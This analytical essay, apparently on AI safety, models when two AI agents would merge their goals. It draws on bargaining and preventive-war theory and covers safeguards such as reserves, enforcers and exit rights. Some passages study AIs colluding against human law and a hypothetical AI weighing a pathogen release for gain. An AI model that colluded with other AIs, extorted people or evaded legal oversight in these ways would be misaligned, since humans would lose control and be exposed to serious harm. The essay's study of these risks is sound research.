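With B's numbers, the elite gets 40 units under absolute rule, 50 under a constitutional monarchy and 30 under democracy. It accepts a constitutional monarchy only if it expects that system to last for at least half of the time it cares about. The middle class could promise to stop at constitutional monarchy, or to compensate the elite under democracy, but once it has power it has no reason to keep either promise. A constitution that prohibited further reform would have to anticipate every way around the prohibition, and contracts between AIs have the same problem.

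Of these models, this one comes closest to the argument for refusing a merger. The elite foresees the change, cannot reverse it, expects to lose more than it gains, and cannot obtain reliable compensation. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin conclude that people often resist changes that would increase efficiency because of the further changes that would follow. People who could replace an arrangement may keep it, even when they prefer an alternative, because they expect the alternative not to last.

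Those with such fears can seek protection instead of refusing. Powell finds the same mechanism in a model of political parties by Rui de Figueiredo. A party that holds office but may soon lose it protects its policies from its successors, even if this makes them work less well. Parties may also run up debt so that their opponents will want to spend less once in office. B could also ask for safeguards that make the merged agent less effective but harder to turn against B. It would accept them if the protection were worth more to it than the lost effectiveness. Suppose B expects a 60% chance of a change that would leave it with 30 units. The merger is then worth 50 − 0.6 × 20 = 38 units to B, so it refuses. If safeguards reduced the chance to 10% but took 5 units from each side in every outcome, the merger would be worth 50 − 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 43 units to B.

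### Where the comparison with states fails

In the war models, a state that rejects a settlement fights, whereas an agent that refuses to merge goes on as before. The agent loses its share of the surplus but destroys nothing, and it may be able to reconsider later. A and B should therefore be more willing to refuse a merger than states that have made the same calculation are to go to war.

A dislike of risk also makes a settlement more attractive to a declining state, because war is the riskier choice. The students in Nanjing, for example, could take up to 10 tokens for certain, or fight for an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. When two agents consider merging, a dislike of risk makes refusal more likely, because the merger is uncertain and each knows roughly what it has if it stays apart.

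States also remain separate after they settle. The rising state breaks its promise because it always wanted more for itself and is now strong enough to demand it. A single merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum has no such wish. Fearon's and Powell's models therefore apply to mergers in which the original sides remain as factions, or in which a company keeps control of the agent it built. They are little help in predicting whether a coherent agent's goal would drift.

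A state that settles, however, keeps its army, so its rival has to leave it something even if its chance of winning has fallen to 0.2. B has nothing left to fight with after it hands over its resources, so its position is like that of a state with a p2 of zero. In the two-period example with c at 0.1, a side that will have no power in the second period fights now whenever its current chance of winning is above 0.6. States would almost never accept such terms from a rival, and B can accept them only because it expects the new agent not to be one.

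The cause of the shift may differ too. In a preventive war, the rising state grows stronger whether or not there is a deal, and the declining state fights to stop it. In a merger, the deal itself may produce the shift, because B gives up the resources that made its outside option worth 40. Fearon discusses a similar case among states. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had clearly wanted to avoid.

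Such a concession does not always lead to war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. One state keeps conceding a little more, and conceding is never worse for it than fighting. War requires a jump in power, as when a concession includes a mountain pass. In Powell's version, where a war destroys 20% of the value, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to ensure fighting. Dai's procedure makes the largest possible jump, since each AI hands over everything. Two AIs that feared such a jump might try to merge in stages or divide some of their resources beforehand, as states have sometimes transferred sources of power to avoid a preventive war.

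If the jump comes only from the merger, B can refuse and keep its 40 units. Refusing doesn't protect B if A will outgrow it anyway. B then resembles the declining state, except that a merger on fixed terms may let it secure a share while it is still strong. Suppose B's outside option will soon fall from 40 units to 20. Even a merger certain to end at 70/30 would leave B with 30 units, 10 more than it could expect from waiting.

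## What staying separate costs

The prospect of a change in the compromise can deter B from merging only if B would do better separate than under the changed compromise. In the example, B would get 50 units from an equal merger and 40 from staying separate, so it gives up 10 units by refusing. B refuses when it expects to lose more than that from a change. If B gave up only 2 units by refusing, it would refuse whenever the chance of a shift to 70/30 was above 10%. If it gave up more than 20 units, it would merge even if the shift were certain.

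The figure of 40 units has been an assumption so far. It depends on what B has to spend resources on as a separate agent, and on what other agents do.

### What a separate agent pays for

As separate agents, A and B continue to spend resources on bargaining, on guarding against each other and perhaps on fighting. They also duplicate some work, for instance when both develop the same technology in secret.

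In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai points out that the costs of getting people with different aims to cooperate grow faster than the number of people, so companies eventually stop growing even in industries that favor size. He argues that a company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid almost all of these costs and could grow much larger.

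A large agent can spread fixed costs over more output, and a monopoly that merges with its monopoly supplier can eliminate one of their two markups. Suppose A is the only maker of a part and B is the only maker of a machine that contains it. They have no other costs, and customers buy 100 − p machines at a price of p dollars. A merged company would charge $50, sell 50 machines and earn $2,500. As separate companies, A charges B $50 for each part, B charges customers $75, and they sell only 25 machines. A earns $1,250 and B earns $625, a quarter less in total. They could recover the whole loss without merging by agreeing to sell 50 machines and divide the $2,500, so the merger is worth this much to them only if they can't enforce such a contract cheaply.

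| Cost of staying separate | Does merging remove it? |
|---|---|
| Fighting and guarding against the partner | Yes, unless the original sides survive as factions |
| Fighting and guarding against outsiders | No, though a larger agent may be harder to threaten |
| Duplicated research and equipment | Yes |
| Bargaining over trades with the partner and enforcing them | Yes, but the two still have to bargain over the merger |
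| Drift in the agent's own goal | No, the merged agent's drift takes its place |

An agent can easily overlook that its own goal may drift even if it stays separate. The experiments on language models described earlier tested single agents, so they are a reason for concern whether or not an agent merges. Suppose B would get its 40 units only if its own goal survived. If that goal and the merged agent's goal each have a 1% chance of being lost in every period, B should merge however long the merger is meant to last, because the risk reduces 50 and 40 in the same proportion. If B's own risk is only 0.5% per period, merging is worthwhile for up to 44 periods. The earlier limit of 22 applies when B's 40 units are safe. Drift counts against a merger only to the extent that it exceeds the drift B would face alone. Capture is different, because an agent that stays separate has no partner inside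 it that could gain from changing its goal.

### When rivals merge

Suppose B expects to end up with 30 units if it merges with A and 40 if it stays separate. It refuses to merge. Then two rivals, C and D, merge. They can now outbid B for resources and threaten it more effectively, so B expects only 25 units if it stays separate. B now accepts the merger with A, even though it trusts the compromise no more than it did before.

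B also accepts greater risks as its outside option gets worse. The table assumes linear utility and an equal merger that would give B 50 units if it held.

| B's outside option | B refuses if a fall to 30 units is likelier than | B refuses if a fall to 10 units is likelier than | B refuses if a fall to 0 is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 35 | 75% | 38% | 30% |
| 30 | never refuses | 50% | 40% |
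| 25 | never refuses | 63% | 50% |

One merger can lead to others. Suppose four equal agents can merge only in two fixed pairs, A with B and C with D. Each agent gets 40 units if nobody merges. Any merged pair will lose 40% of its 100 units to drift, leaving 30 for each agent. If only one pair merges, each agent in the other pair gets 25, so that pair would do better by merging too.

| Units for each agent in a pair | The other pair stays separate | The other pair merges |
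|---|---|---|
| Its own pair stays separate | 40 | 25 |
| Its own pair merges | 30 | 30 |

Neither pair wants to merge first, but each will follow if the other does. All four agents would rather that nobody merged, and nobody will as long as each pair is confident that the other won't. A pair loses that confidence if the other finds a more stable design. If C and D would lose only 10% to drift, they would merge and get 45 units each. A and B would then merge too and get 30 each, 10 less than they had at the start.

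These figures assume that the 15 units each outsider loses are wasted, for example on defense. If the merged pair takes them instead, merging first is worth 30 + 15 = 45 units to each member, so merging is the better choice in both columns. Both pairs then merge, their advantages cancel out, and all four agents end up with 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and being confident that the other pair won't merge no longer helps. To stay separate, the agents would need an enforceable ban on mergers and a way to detect secret ones.

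B's outside option can also get worse when no agents have merged their goals. Dai thinks some countries may place all their productive resources under copies of a single AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, as soon as this is feasible. They could then outcompete countries unwilling to do the same. Such a rival would have no compromise that could change, so it would not have this reason to hold back.

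### The case for law and trade

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Robin Hanson argues that agents can cooperate well without sharing values, provided they share a legal system. He compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. Most people would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and feel safe from theft and violence. They would care much less about how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, he says, others have little reason to care what that is.

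Once robots are far more capable than humans, the better comparison is with choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbors to respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could then have a long and prosperous future if the robots use the same law with humans as among themselves.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that trade is a poor substitute for a partner that wants you to get what you want. It compares what you gain by trading with the world economy to what you would gain if the world economy wanted above all to please you. A merged agent with equal weights falls between the two, since it cares about B's goal but equally about A's.

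The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems create, would always have certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says it would be far easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. To merge safely, B needs something close to the proof Chalmers described, because it won't be there to respond if the goal changes. If B stays separate, it can stop paying a partner that breaks its contract.

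Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose laws that would make such trade possible for AIs by giving them some of the rights that corporations already have, including the rights to own property and make contracts. They use game-theoretic models to argue that under present law, humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging.

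Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He imagines a paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability. If it steals or fights, it risks being imprisoned or shut down, and then it would make no paperclips. If it can own property, it can buy or manufacture them openly and will probably end up with more. Barnett admits that this wouldn't work for an agent that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thinks few agents would.

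A critic in the same discussion answered that the paperclip maximizer might do better by owning property and also breaking the law in secret. The critic gave the example of an AI that could double its wealth by releasing a pathogen, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. If it started with 40 units, it would have 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average after the crime. Only a chance of being caught above 50% would deter an agent with linear utility. Barnett had cited Fearon's argument that rational parties can usually find a settlement better than conflict. The critic replied that the settlement here would be extortion, and that the AI could come back five minutes after being paid with a higher demand.

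Law also has to survive among agents that could profit by abandoning it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. This can work as long as no agent is more powerful than all the others combined. To overturn it, conspirators have to win over a majority without anyone reporting them. Each conspirator also has reason to fear being in the next minority that the majority robs. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both might also deter AIs.

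Reliable mergers would make it easier for agents to conspire against the law. Six of ten equal agents must conspire to form a majority, but if the ten have merged into five pairs, only three must. The two halves of a merged agent also have no reason to fear each other. Agents that refuse to merge because they expect the compromise to change therefore help keep the law stable, since power stays spread over more parties.

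The same article argues that law is more likely to fail when an obvious line divides society, because everyone can then guess who will side with whom. It recommends a wide variety of robots and the same laws for all of them. A division between agents that can merge and agents that can't might be such a line.

### Dai's answer and the pressure to simplify

Dai claimed, in reply to Hanson, that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. He concluded that trying to preserve human laws into the AI era would probably be futile, to the extent that AIs are likely to have this ability.

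In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson calls it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge into one system. He has also doubted that AIs would coordinate much better than humans do, since even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai answered that most coordination costs in the real world seem to come from differences in values. He added that AI designers can explore many more kinds of minds than evolution did, and will look for ones that coordinate well because these have a competitive advantage.

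Dai's answer to Hanson depends on AIs expecting mergers to last. AIs that could merge but expected capture would still need a way to coexist, and law is an obvious candidate, though they might not extend it to everyone. In *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, one participant points to the European powers, which fought each other constantly yet divided up much of the world at the expense of the people living there. A skeptic replied that AIs differ from foreign conquerors because humans build them and they initially serve particular humans. For B, the European example means that rivals can worsen its outside option just by making a treaty with each other.

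Barnett expects AIs to gradually get better at coordinating, with some better at it than others. Power would then concentrate slowly enough for people to notice and respond. He thinks humans will hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do, leaving the problem of perfect mergers to smarter successors. One critic replied that people have noticed many harms, such as climate change, without doing enough to stop them. A gradual decline in B's outside option would give B time to look for other protection, but B will still accept the 30 units once that option is worth less.

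Dai also worries about agents that can't easily merge. Humans, and AIs that share human values, may have no explicit utility function to offer. They would feel pressure to give themselves one, either to join a winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. Dai expects them to do this before they fully understand what their utility functions should be.

Ngo agrees that simple goals make it easier to join. He says that if a small council were to decide the future of AGI, a dictatorship could bargain for a seat for its ruler, while a democracy might be divided over giving its current leader so much power.

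Suppose B can merge only by simplifying its goal, which would then capture only part of what B cares about. If B could get 40 units by staying separate, it would not simplify its goal for an expected 30 from merging. If it could get only 25 by staying separate, it would simplify its goal as long as the new version kept more than 25/30, or about 83%, of what B valued. At 90%, the merger is worth 27 units to B, and at 80% it is worth 24. Dai worries that B will have to make this choice before it can estimate the percentage.

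Ngo gives several reasons for optimism. The universe is very large, which leaves room for deals that benefit everyone. Most agents alive at any time don't want their goals simplified, so they have a strong incentive to work together to limit this kind of competition. Powerful agents might also devote some resources to their weaker predecessors' values, to reduce conflict between generations. Another participant suggested that a simple goal can stand in for a complicated one. For instance, the merged agent's goal could be to keep humans alive and return their resources to them later.

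An agreement to limit competition has the same problem as the ban on mergers among the four agents. Reassuring one another may be enough if no agent gains by simplifying first, but they need enforcement if the first to simplify gains by making the others worse off.

### When the outside option is good enough

B can refuse an unstable merger and still do well if its property is secure, it can enforce trades easily, size brings few advantages and no rival has merged. The first two conditions depend largely on law, so good law makes agents more selective about merging. Suppose B loses 10 units by staying separate: 4 to guarding its property, 3 to enforcing trades and 3 to the disadvantages of being small. If better courts halved the first two losses, B's outside option would rise from 40 units to 43.5. B would then refuse a merger if it saw more than a 32.5% chance of ending with 30 units, whereas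 before the chance had to exceed 50%.

B may stop refusing if C and D merge into a rival. If B lost 15 units to that rival, its outside option would fall from 43.5 to 28.5, and it would again accept a certain 30. B would keep refusing only if it lost less than 13.5 units. Courts could keep the loss below that by stopping the rival from seizing B's property, but only while the rival was weaker than everyone else combined. They could do little if B was losing because the rival produced the same goods more cheaply.

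## Dividing resources first and merging in stages

In the 70/30 case, A is willing to compensate B, but it can offer only promises about what the merged agent will do later. A front-loaded split avoids relying on these promises because it divides resources before or at the merger. B keeps whatever it holds outside the merged agent, even when the weights change. If those resources cover B's expected loss, the fifth premise of the argument for refusal fails and B can merge.

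The two agents could divide everything and never merge. There would then be no merged agent to drift or be captured, but they would lose any savings that only a merger can bring. Or they could set part of the resources aside for B and merge the rest. This differs from having the merged agent guarantee B a minimum result, which would be another promise about how that agent will act later.

### How much B has to keep

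Suppose A and B each bring 50 units of resources. Together these produce 100 units of value in a merger and 80 outside it, so a unit of resources is worth 1 inside and 0.8 outside. Both agents expect the merged agent to end up favoring A by 70 to 30. They set aside k units for B and merge the remaining 100 − k. B then expects

0.8k + 0.3 × (100 − k) = 30 + 0.5k.

This reaches B's outside option of 40 when k is 20. A expects 0.7 × (100 − k), which is at least 40 when k is at most about 42.9. Both will therefore merge if the set-aside is between 20 and 42.9 units.

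At k = 20, B gets 16 units from its reserve and 24 from the merger, exactly 40 in total, and A gets 56. Together they get 96, so 4 units are lost because the reserve is less productive outside the merger. To gain equally, the agents have to set aside 33.3 units. Each then gets 46.7, compared with 50 from a merger both could trust.

A doesn't have to give B anything to create the reserve. B brought 50 units, so it can keep 20 as a reserve and hand over 30. The reserve also lowers what A's side eventually gets from 70 units to 56, which is below the 60-unit limit in Powell's condition.

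B has to keep more if it expects a worse share:

| Share of the merged agent's output that B expects | Least that B must keep | What B still hands over | What A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11.1 | 38.9 | 57.8 |
| 30% | 20 | 30 | 56 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 |
| 10% | 42.9 | 7.1 | 51.4 |
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 40, since nothing is left to merge |

The figures near the bottom of the last column are too high because they assume that every unit in the merged agent is worth 1 even when B has contributed almost nothing. If the surplus is instead proportional to what B hands over, B has to keep 22.7 units when it expects a 30% share, and A gets 50.9. When B expects 10%, it has to keep 44.1, and A gets only 42.4. As B's expected share approaches zero, its reserve grows to its whole stake and A's gain disappears.

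A front-loaded split also fails if each agent expects to be the loser. Suppose A and B both think they will get only 30% of the merged agent's output. Each unit that B keeps raises B's expected value by 0.5, but each unit that A keeps lowers it by 0.3, because the merged agent has less to share. The same holds for A. Both would be satisfied only if they kept all 100 units between them.

Reserves work better when the agents agree about the risk and dislike it. In the earlier case of an 80/20 or 20/80 split at even odds, two agents with logarithmic utility gained nothing by merging, and neither could compensate the other. But if each keeps 20 units and merges the other 20, each will end up with either 60 or 30. An agent with logarithmic utility values that gamble at 42.4 units, more than the 40 it started with, so both gain from the smaller merger.

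### Who holds the reserve

In Dai's procedure, both original AIs shut down after the transfer. If B holds back a reserve, something that still has B's goal must manage it, so B must either keep running in some form or build a smaller successor. The new machine must also accept B's partial transfer as complete, because Dai designed it to carry out the compromise only once it holds both sides' resources.

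The surviving part of B can watch the merged agent and object if the weights change. It can also bargain, which makes renegotiation possible again. A will want to know that this part is no larger than agreed, because B should have contributed any resources it hides.

B must also be able to defend the reserve. With 20 units against the merged agent's 80, it needs a four-to-one defensive advantage or help from someone else. Suppose the merged agent eventually seizes the reserve with probability q and divides it 70/30 like everything else. B then has to keep at least 20 / (1 − q) units. If q is 50%, B must keep 40 units. If q is 60%, B must keep all 50 of its units and has no reason to merge.

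For some goals, B can avoid this problem by spending the reserve before the merger. If B wants paperclips, it can make them first. Nobody then has to manage a reserve, although the merged agent must have no reason to melt the paperclips down for their metal. This won't work for a goal that needs continuing effort, such as keeping a species alive.

A may also worry about what B keeps. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation*, a study of how adversaries make concessions, discusses how a lack of credible commitment can cause trouble when the assets at stake confer future power. A would prefer that B reserve valuable but harmless assets. B needs some assets that can protect the others, and those may also be useful for an attack. They might settle on assets that are hard to use against A but less useful to B. A reserved unit would then be worth less than 0.8, and B would need more of them.

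### Resources that nobody owns yet

The calculation assumes that the 100 units are available when the agents merge. If two AIs merge before they expand into space, most of what they will ever control is still out of reach. For example, if they have only 10 units between them, B can't keep 20.

How serious this is depends on how agents will acquire the new resources. In one of several possibilities that Forethought considers in its March 2026 paper on early deals, governments auction the rights to stars or sunlight, and someone with twice the wealth can buy twice as much. Present wealth is then a fair substitute for future wealth, and people can place it in escrow. B could keep a fifth of today's resources and expect to buy about a fifth of what comes up for sale.

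In another case, a government gives every citizen the same certificate for a share of the stars. If these certificates become most of the world's wealth, what people own today will hardly matter, and a large deal will have to commit income that nobody has received yet. Forethought notes that escrow can't hold such income and that courts in most common-law countries generally won't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If the resources can't be owned or traded at all, the parties can exchange only influence over how others use them, for instance by agreeing to support each other's proposals.

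Two AIs that expand without any government may keep what they reach first. In that case, a reserve that B holds back from the merger keeps its share of total resources only if it grows as fast as the merged agent's holdings. If B keeps a fifth of everything, and its reserve grows by 8% per period while the merged agent's holdings grow by 10%, the reserve is only about 9% of the total after 50 periods. Economies of scale are one of the main reasons to merge, and they would make the merged agent's holdings grow faster than B's reserve.

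### Agreeing while the odds are even

The two agents could still decide now how to divide resources they acquire later. Forethought models such a deal between the United States and China, using an example of two great powers in which the winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1.

If a power has logarithmic utility and a probability p of winning, it values the gamble at 10^(4p) units. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power gets what its gamble is worth to it.

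| Chance that the stronger power wins | Its gamble is worth | The weaker power's gamble is worth | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both powers accept an equal split as long as the stronger power's chance is no more than about 92%. Above that, they can still agree on an unequal split.

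Forethought also shows that both powers should expect the surplus to shrink while they wait, even if the odds are already uneven. Suppose one has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. New information will move its chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685. If they always divided the surplus equally, the stronger power would still have a reason to wait for better terms. But the weaker one can offer it a larger share of today's surplus, so that both do better by agreeing early.

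These enormous gains depend on the powers' dislike of risk. To a power with linear utility, the gamble at even odds is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from an equal split. Racing wastes nothing in Forethought's example, so two such powers would gain nothing from the deal. A and B gain from their deal even with linear utility, because they avoid wasting 20 units. A paperclip maximizer that values each paperclip as much as the one before would need a similar reason to make a deal, such as avoiding waste.

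Forethought's deal divides all the resources without a merger. The sides agree early, but most of the resources change hands later, when one side may be strong enough to take them all. So the whole deal, not just a reserve like B's 20 units, needs protection from a stronger agent.

### Ways to enforce a division

One way to protect the deal is for both sides to grow in proportion, so that neither can win with a single move. If one grows too fast or takes something extra, the other retaliates. Forethought says this can work if each side can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. It compares the idea to the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, which relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that both countries would remain vulnerable to retaliation.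 The arrangement could fail if one side secretly built up a decisive technology.

This method suits two sides of similar strength. B's reserve is a quarter the size of the merged agent's holdings, so B would prefer strong defenses to mutual vulnerability.

Each side could also install AI systems that punish violations automatically, even when punishment no longer serves any purpose. Such a system could respond to a small violation with a small penalty, or damage its own side if that side broke the deal. In the example, capture moves 20 units from B's side to A's, so a device that would destroy more than 20 units of A's holdings would remove the motive for capture. It would not prevent drift, because nobody decides to drift. It could also go off by mistake, and a 10% chance of wrongly destroying 25 units is an average loss of 2.5 units. Forethought adds that inspection remains a problem, since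 each side has to verify that the other's device works as claimed.

The two sides could instead build an enforcer together. It would serve as the trusted third party that, as Dai had noticed, is missing when only two groups of minds are left. Forethought imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that are bound to uphold the deal. Such a force has never been feasible among humans, partly because everyone would compete to capture it, but Forethought hopes that AI systems designed by both sides could be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

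If A and B could build such a system, they might also be able to build a merged agent that keeps to its compromise. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online discussion of Forethought's paper, one participant proposes that the United States and China do this by jointly building a superintelligence aligned to "the good", which would also solve the enforcement problem. Another calls this essentially a values handshake and adds that the combined powers could present a united front to any alien civilization. A third would prefer the two countries to agree not to build a superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely.

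An enforcer has an easier task than a merged agent, because recognizing when someone is seizing B's reserve is much simpler than weighing two goals against each other in every decision. But the enforcer also has to be strong. Suppose A and B take its resources from the 80 units they would otherwise merge. The enforcer would need more than 30 of those units to outweigh the rest when combined with B's reserve of 20, and the whole surplus is only 20. If defending takes half as many resources as attacking, 13.3 units are enough, though that is still most of the surplus. Using an existing court or a group of other agents would take less from A and B, because they would not have to supply all of the enforcer's resources.

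A more modest option is a deal that expires. The parties might agree only on resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. An expiry date limits the harm a bad agreement can do. However, whoever is stronger at the end will get better terms in the next deal, so both sides may start competing to be stronger before the first deal expires.

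Forethought is unsure whether any of this would keep a deal between great powers in place, but is more hopeful than not. It suggests the powers could combine several methods and gradually merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and later their currencies, so that each comes to depend on the other.

### Merging in ten steps

A gradual merger would let B see how the new agent behaves before handing over everything. Suppose A and B each start with 50 units of resources and transfer 5 at a time. After five steps, the merged agent holds 50 units and the originals hold 25 each. Together they could still force it to return what they gave. After the sixth step, it holds 60 units against their combined 40, so control passes to the merged agent.

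If B expects a 70/30 outcome once nobody can stop the merged agent, it will refuse the sixth step, because it would get 30 units by going on and 40 by taking its resources back. It might get 45 by leaving the merger half finished, since its 25 units outside the merged agent are worth 20 and an equal share of the merged agent's 50 is worth 25.

Whether B also refuses the first step depends on how much half a merger is worth. If each step produces its share of the surplus, both agents take five steps and stop. But if the surplus appears only when the merger is complete, the first five steps produce nothing, and the agents end up worse off if each step uses up even a few resources. B knows it will stop before the sixth step, so in this case it refuses the first.

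Making the steps smaller doesn't help if control passes all at once, since some step will always be decisive. For B, that step may also come much earlier than the sixth. The two agents can force the merged agent to return their resources only if A takes B's side. If A would rather help a merged agent that favors A, B is outweighed after the first step, when A and the merged agent together hold 55 units and B holds 45.

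Gradual cooperation is also harder when each side would like the other to contribute while it holds back. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. One of their examples is disarmament, since a country may find it hard to rebuild complex weapons it has destroyed. A player who is cheated can't take back what it has given and can only refuse to give more. Both players must therefore always have something left to offer, so cooperation has to rise gradually.

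In one version of the model, cooperating at level c lowers a player's own payoff by c²/2 and raises the other player's by c. Both would do best at a level of 1. But as they approach it, another small increase by both brings almost no net gain, while a player that holds back still avoids nearly the full reduction in its own payoff. If each period counts 80% as much as the one before, they do best by starting at 0.4 and rising toward 0.8, which they never reach. More patient players get closer to 1, and the loss from falling short disappears as they come to value the future as much as the present.

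If what one side loses by giving up a unit is in constant proportion to what the other side gains, sufficiently patient players can approach full cooperation. When the loss is half the gain, and each period again counts 80% as much as the last, they reach about 38% of full cooperation in the first period, 61% in the second and 90% in the fifth. If they counted each period no more than half as much as the last, they would not cooperate at all.

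Merging in stages can fail if the agents know which stage is last. Lockwood and Thomas describe contributions to a public project in which completion brings no extra benefit. Nobody contributes in the final period, because no later contributions can follow as a reward. Nobody then contributes in the second-to-last period for the same reason, and so on back to the first. A ten-step merger has a last step, so it could unravel in the same way.

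Dai's machine offers some protection against this kind of unraveling. If it waits until both sides have delivered their resources for a step before using them for the compromise, neither side gains by holding back. But this doesn't address the refusal of the sixth step, which comes from fear of the merged agent. That fear doesn't arise in Lockwood and Thomas's model, where cooperation never gives one player power over the other.

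The early steps can still provide useful information. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that the merged agent has a flaw that will lead to a 70/30 split, which again makes the merger worth only 38 units to B. Suppose also that five reversible steps would reveal such a flaw, if it exists, half the time. If they reveal nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%, and completing the merger is worth 41.4 units to B. If they reveal a flaw, B takes back its resources and has 40. On average the trial leaves B with 41 units, so it is worth trying if it uses less than 1 unit of B's resources.

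Merging in stages works best against drift, which may show up in early mistakes. It is less reliable against deliberate capture, because A could hide a device in the machine and set it to do nothing until the sixth step.

### The right to leave

B could also ask for a right to leave after the merger is complete. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) shows how such a right can help a weak member join a federation. In its model, two states produce more together than apart. In each period, one of them is in charge and proposes how to divide the output. The other can accept the proposal or block it, but blocking causes losses for both.

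A and B each produce 40 units per period alone and 100 together. Suppose blocking leaves each with 32. Whichever state is in charge offers the other 32 and keeps 68. If A is in charge 90% of the time, B gets 0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 68 = 35.6 units on average, which is less than the 40 it produces alone, so it doesn't join.

Now suppose B may leave at any point by losing 2 units once, and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. B would leave if A kept offering it 32, so A has to offer about 37. B then gets 40.1 units on average and joins, while A gets 59.9. B never leaves, but if leaving meant losing more than about 3.1 units, B would still refuse to join.

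When power is more balanced, the right makes no difference. If A is in charge only 60% of the time, B gets 46.4 units on average with or without it. B expects to be in charge often enough that it would not leave over a bad period.

States in a federation keep their own territory, so they can leave and go back to producing 40 units. After Dai's kind of merger, someone else would have to use the exit right on B's behalf, such as an archived copy of B or a trustee outside the merger. The merged agent would then have to return B's resources, and it would count this as a loss once its weights had shifted. An exit right therefore needs either a strong enforcer or a merged agent that still honors its terms. With a reserve, B has already taken out what it needs.

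Many scholars oppose exit rights even where someone could enforce them. Leventoglu and colleagues count only four countries whose constitutions explicitly allow secession: Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Their work responds to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned that a right to secede would invite blackmail and make everyday political decisions more dangerous. The discussion paper *Political Bargaining in a Federation* argues that regions may distort their political choices to strengthen their bargaining position. These distortions can be so inefficient that the federation becomes unattractive even to the minority that the right to secede was supposed to protect.

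The same can happen between A and B. Suppose B's part of the merger comes to run the power supply. If it left at a bad moment, B would have 38 units and A would have 15. B's part threatens to leave, and the two bargain again. If each gets what it would have after a breakup plus half of the remaining 47 units, B ends up with 61.5 and A with 38.5. A would have done better staying separate. If A foresees this, it refuses to merge, even though the compromise was fair and B asked for the right to leave only to protect itself.

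A fee for leaving can reduce the threat. If B has to pay A 5 units when it leaves, a breakup gives B 33 and A 20. The same bargaining then gives B 56.5 and A 43.5, so A is willing to merge. B also keeps some protection, because leaving with 33 units is better than a captured share of 30. Any fee between 1.5 and 8 units would satisfy both conditions. But A and B have to set the fee before they know how much damage an exit would do, and a fee above 8 would make B's right to leave useless.

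## Agreeing on outcomes instead of goals

When there is too little to set aside before the merger, B has to rely on the merger's terms. The two sides can agree on what the merged agent will try to achieve, as in the mergers Dai described, or on observable results, such as how much of a resource each side's projects receive. Someone who cannot read the merged agent's goal may still be able to check a result.

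### A clause about goals and a clause about energy

Suppose A and B are considering two clauses. One reads "maximize half of A's utility plus half of B's". The other reads "each year at least 40% of energy goes to projects B's charter names". B draws up this charter, a list of projects, before the merger. The merged agent has 100 units of energy, and each unit produces one unit of value for the side whose goal it serves. For B, 40% of the energy is then worth as much as staying separate.

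If a successor copies B's utility function with errors, it will still try to follow the goal clause, but it will give half the weight to a mistaken version of B's utility. An inspector could prove the mistake only by knowing what B really wanted. Under the energy clause, a meter would show if B's share fell from 40% to 35%, but it wouldn't detect a change in how the agent interprets the charter. If the charter names the restoration of wetlands, and the agent comes to count ornamental ponds as wetlands, energy spent on ponds will count toward B's 40%.

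The energy clause also limits renegotiation. In the earlier example, A's faction raised its share to 70 units because it could leave with 60. If a court enforces the energy clause, B's faction can insist on 40. A's faction then gets 60 whether it stays or leaves, so it gains nothing by threatening to leave. The clause doesn't protect the original B from its own faction, whose goals may have changed and which could sell its right to the energy.

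If capture moved the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, B would get 30 units under the goal clause. An enforced energy clause would keep B at 40, provided the merged agent runs the named projects as B would have. The energy clause secures B a measurable share of a resource, but B still depends on the merged agent to use that share well by B's standards.

### How large a guarantee has to be

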